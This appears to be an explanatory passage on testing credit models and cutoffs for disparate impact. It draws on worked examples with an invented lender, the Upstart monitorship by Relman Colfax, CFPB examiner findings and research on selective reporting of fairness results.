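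Estimating group membership from names and addresses can hide much of a gap in approval rates, even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose half of the invented lender's 2,000 applicants each have an 80 per cent probability of belonging to group B, and the other half each have a 20 per cent probability. The lender approves 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B, and these rates don't vary with name or address. It therefore approves 64 per cent of the first half and 76 per cent of the second. If each applicant is counted towards both groups in proportion to these probabilities, the estimated approval rates are 73.6 per cent for group A and 66.4 per cent for group B. The estimated adverse impact ratio is then 0.90, while the true ratio is 0.75.

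If the lender then lowers its cutoff from 80 per cent to 65 per cent, the true ratio rises to 0.87 and the estimate rises to 0.95. The estimate shows less than half of the improvement.

Proportional counting is accurate when people with the same estimated probability of belonging to group B have the same chance of approval whatever their actual group. It understates the gap if group B's members are approved less often than others with the same probability, as in the example. Counting only people with a probability of at least 80 per cent can overstate the gap, because they tend to live in segregated neighbourhoods and may have lower scores than other Black applicants.

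### Choosing among the cutoffs

The lender should set its limits before it sees the results. Suppose the invented lender decides that at most 12 per cent of its loans may default and that profit must be at least 95 per cent of the highest available. It then calculates approvals, error rates, defaults and profit at every cutoff.

A cutoff of 95 per cent fails the profit test because it yields 450, against a maximum of 675. A cutoff of 65 per cent fails both the profit and default-rate tests, with a profit of 435 and a default rate of 14.9 per cent. The remaining cutoffs, 90 and 80 per cent, yield the same profit. The lender chooses 80 per cent because its adverse impact ratio is 0.75, compared with 0.62 at 90 per cent.

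Next the lender runs both cutoffs on the newest applications. If 80 still gives the better ratio, the lender keeps that cutoff. If it doesn't, the lender has to wait for more applications before testing other cutoffs, because applications used repeatedly to find a cutoff that works are no longer an independent check.

The lender records its limits, every cutoff it tried, which one it chose and why it rejected the others. These records may matter in court, and they let a later reviewer see how many attempts it took to find a good result.

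### Searching for the model and the cutoff together

Many lenders choose a model first and then a cutoff. This can go wrong because the model with the smaller gap at one cutoff may have the larger gap at another. Suppose the invented lender compares its current model with a new one, setting each model's cutoff so that it would make the same number of loans with either.

| Loans | Present model: A and B approved | Ratio | New model: A and B approved | Ratio |
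|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 650 and 400 | 0.62 | 620 and 430 | 0.69 |
| 1,400 | 800 and 600 | 0.75 | 820 and 580 | 0.71 |
| 1,720 | 920 and 800 | 0.87 | 940 and 780 | 0.83 |

A strict lender would prefer the new model, and a lenient one would prefer the present model. If the lender switched to the new model while making 1,050 loans and later expanded to 1,400, its ratio would be lower than if it had kept the present model. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that a test of approval rates assesses a model combined with a decision rule, not the model alone.

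It is unclear how often real credit models change rank as the cutoff changes, but a test on hiring suggests that rankings can be fairly stable. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) compared AI models that scored CVs, and measured how often repeated runs changed a CV's label between fit and unfit. One model was the least consistent at all 91 cutoffs from 5 to 95. Among the models accessed through an online service, a different model was the most consistent at cutoffs from 22 to 73, but another matched or beat it at 23 of the remaining cutoffs. The study did not measure gaps between groups.

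The safest approach is to calculate results for every combination of model and cutoff and prefer a model that also does well at nearby cutoffs. A model with a small gap between groups at a cutoff of 80 per cent but large gaps at 78 and 82 has probably benefited from chance. But combining 20 models with 30 cutoffs gives 600 candidates, so the best-looking one is more likely to be a fluke than if the lender had tried only a few.

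### The Upstart monitorship

In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders' use of education data could disadvantage people who attended minority-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings but stopped using colleges' average admission test scores. That December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax test its model.

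Upstart's model predicts default and early repayment. A second program turns the predictions into an interest rate, and Upstart offers the loan only if the rate is below a lender's maximum. That maximum works as the cutoff, and it differs between lenders. Relman Colfax used the most permissive maximum, which belonged to a bank with a large share of the loans.

Relman Colfax noted that a bank with a low maximum might refuse more people and show a larger gap in approvals, while a bank with a high maximum might approve more people and show a larger gap in interest rates. The approval figures come from the second kind of bank, where an approval gap is less likely to appear.

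Relman Colfax considered a search for alternatives necessary when a group's adverse impact ratio fell below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's 0.80. In the first quarter of 2021, only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, and the exact figure is confidential. Black applicants also had higher interest rates on average, but the difference was within the firm's limit for price disparities.

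The search tried many combinations of the model's inputs and settings. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) focused on two of the resulting models and measured their accuracy with Upstart's confidential error score, on which lower is better.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
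| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exact. Relman Colfax found that the model overpredicted defaults, so the real losses might be smaller. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. Model 4 missed more defaulters and wrongly flagged fewer borrowers who repaid, as also happens when a lender lowers its cutoff. Both models led to more loans, so some of the improvement in the ratios may have come from extra lending rather than better ranking.

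Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its own model before the tests were finished. Black, Koepke and colleagues see the search as evidence that lenders can find less discriminatory models in practice, even with limited effort. The search does show that lenders can find candidates, but Upstart never used Model 2.

### How much accuracy a lender should give up

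Upstart and Relman Colfax never agreed on how much worse an alternative model could perform. A model's error score varies with the data used to test it. Relman Colfax divided the data into five parts, tested the existing model on each and found that the average error had a standard error of 10 points. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative whose average error was within 10 points of the existing model's should serve the business equally well. Model 2 was within that range, but Model 4 wasn't.

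It supported the argument by training a new pair of models on older loans. On loans from the same period as the training data, the less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse than the other. On loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of five parts of the data. The test was imperfect because the firm had used the later loans to decide which inputs to remove.

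Upstart preferred to test both models on the same parts of the data and measure the difference directly. Relman Colfax's final report (2024) describes the result as an impasse. Upstart argued that its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt an alternative model, because the existing one was built to maximize accuracy.

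Upstart's method of measurement is better because it compares the two models directly, which removes the variation that arises when some parts of the data are hard for both. Under Relman Colfax's method, an alternative model could do worse on every part and still fall within the accepted range. That range also depends on how much testing the lender does. Relman Colfax calculated that it would shrink to about 5 points with 15 parts instead of five, and Model 2 would then only just pass.

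Relman Colfax is right that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. Upstart itself usually required a new model to improve the average error by at least one point to justify the cost of an update. It is more useful to express the difference as lost profit, because a court or a bank can judge a loss of 3.6 per cent of expected profit more easily than a difference of 4.8 points in a confidential score.

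Some lenders decide in advance how much performance they will give up, such as a fall of up to 5 per cent in the KS statistic. This statistic is the largest difference at any cutoff between the share of good borrowers approved and the share of defaulters approved. Like the AUC, it doesn't change when the lender moves the cutoff, so a limit for cutoff changes has to be set on profit or losses.

Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including starting a search at 0.90. Because of operating costs, it planned to use its newest method only below 0.80 and an older one between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart's paper *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* reports that removing inputs made its models less accurate without making them much fairer, and that adjusting settings helped only a little. Upstart now trains its main model for accuracy alone, then uses adversarial training to build a second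 model that adjusts the predictions. If the older method is one of those that worked poorly, searches between 0.80 and 0.90 are unlikely to find much improvement. Relman Colfax did not check Upstart's claims about the newest method.

### What federal examiners reported in January 2025

The CFPB's examiners ran similar searches at credit card lenders. According to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), Black and Hispanic applicants had worse approval and pricing outcomes than white applicants, and some scoring models contributed to the gap. The examiners used free, publicly available software to build alternatives to the lenders' models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

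The CFPB didn't name the lenders or say how large the reductions were, so the finding is hard to check. The examiners kept the lenders' "credit strategy" the same, which suggests they were comparing models, not cutoffs.

They told the card lenders to search for alternatives and to document the business need each model served, the standard for judging whether it met that need, and why the lender chose that model. Some car lenders' models had more than a thousand inputs. Those lenders kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, without assessing how much it added.

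These instructions no longer describe federal policy. The CFPB published them on the Friday before President Trump's inauguration to record its "then current thinking", as a speaker on a podcast from the law firm Troutman put it. The CFPB's 2026 rule rejects disparate impact claims under the credit act, so an examiner who follows it has no reason to order a search aimed only at disparate impact. The procedure is still useful to mortgage lenders and to lenders in states that allow disparate impact claims.

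### Selective reporting and small samples

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn in *D-Hacking* that a lender searching through many models for the least discriminatory one can, even by accident, produce a result that holds only in the test data. They call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until something looks statistically significant.

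Researchers trained four types of model to approve men and women at similar rates. They randomly divided the data into training and test sets ten times and measured the gap each time. These are the results for mortgage applications from Boston, in percentage points.

| Model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the division where logistic regression did best |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
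| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was by far the worst on average, but a lender that reported only that one division could present it as the fairest.

A lender can also choose what to measure. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes people who test only the protected attributes on which a system does well, or try several definitions of fairness and report the one it satisfies. If a lender has lowered its cutoff, the definition it reports is most likely to be the adverse impact ratio.

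Sampling error makes all this easier. If a and b are the approval rates of groups A and B, and N and M are their numbers of applicants, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the adverse impact ratio is approximately

√[(1 − a)/(aN) + (1 − b)/(bM)].

The following table applies this to a lender that approves 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B, so the measured ratio is always 0.75.

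| Group A applicants | Group B applicants | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.60 to 0.94 |

With 100 applicants in group B, the lender can't tell whether it meets the four-fifths rule. Suppose it tests 20 models that all have a true ratio of 0.75, each on a different random sample of that size. The best result will typically be about 0.87, but that model's expected ratio on new applicants is still 0.75.

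Comparing two cutoffs on the same model is more reliable, because most decisions are the same at both. When the invented lender lowers its cutoff from 80 to 65 per cent, the rise from 0.75 to 0.87 is about six standard errors with 1,000 applicants in each group, but only a little over two if group B has 100 applicants.

Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2024) treat an audit across subgroups as testing many hypotheses at once. If a lender runs independent tests on 20 groups that have no real gaps, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

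Black, Gillis and Hall recommend repeating fairness tests on different divisions of the data and reporting confidence intervals, as developers already do for accuracy. Lenders could also commit to a testing plan in advance and record every analysis. A regulator could test the model on a population the lender hasn't seen.

### When the applicants or the economy change

A cutoff that works well on last year's applicants can work badly on this year's. Black, Gillis and Hall also trained their models on applications from Boston's urban county and tested them on applications from a more rural area nearby. Logistic regression's gap grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The random forest had the smallest gap in the urban county, but the support vector machine had the smallest gap in the more rural area.

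Changes in marketing can have the same effect. Suppose an advertising campaign brings the invented lender 200 more applicants from group B, all in its lowest score band. With its cutoff still at 80 per cent, the lender still approves 600 people in group B, but now out of 1,200 applicants instead of 1,000, and the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.63. If it instead stopped advertising to the 200 group B applicants who were already in that band, and they no longer applied, the ratio would rise to 0.94 without anyone gaining a loan. Relman Colfax warns lenders not to be reassured by a good test result if their marketing has already screened people out.

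In a recession, the lender may raise its cutoff and undo the improvement. In the lending simulation in *Systemic Fairness* (2023), a higher cutoff widened the gap between groups' true positive rates, though adding a second lender partly offset this. Gillis and colleagues found the opposite when they simulated tightening, so the effect on error rates depends on the applicants.

The improvement can also disappear even if the cutoff doesn't change. If a recession lowers everyone's chance of repaying by 10 percentage points and the lender updates its scores, people who used to score 80 per cent now score 70. A cutoff of 80 then admits only the top two bands, and the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.62. A lender planning to keep a lower cutoff should therefore test it on records from both good and bad years.

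### When one group gains and another loses

A change that narrows the gap for one group can widen it for another. In a hypothetical example from Relman Colfax, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A lender that rejected every alternative that made any group worse off would give up a large improvement for Black applicants to avoid a tiny decline for women.

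The firm therefore accepted a small loss for one group unless it pushed that group's ratio below 0.90 or significantly worsened a ratio already below that level. It also ruled out alternatives that predicted risk meaningfully less accurately for another group. When several alternatives passed, it suggested choosing the one that most reduced the total shortfall, the number of extra approvals the affected groups would need to match the comparison group's rate. For the invented lender, group B's shortfall is 200 people with a cutoff of 80 per cent and 120 with a cutoff of 65 per cent.

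### Monitoring the new cutoff

After changing the cutoff, the lender should recalculate the ratios at both the old and new cutoffs, regularly and whenever it updates the model, using the same method to estimate race each time. If the ratio falls by the same amount at both cutoffs, the cause is probably a change in the applicants rather than the choice of cutoff.

The lender also needs to track the newly approved borrowers separately. When the invented lender lowers its cutoff from 90 per cent to 80, it makes 350 extra loans and expects 70 of them to default. If borrowers default independently, chance alone could produce about 55 to 85 defaults. If 100 default, then probably either the score overestimated repayment in that band or the economy has worsened. The lender would then be losing money on loans it expected to break even.
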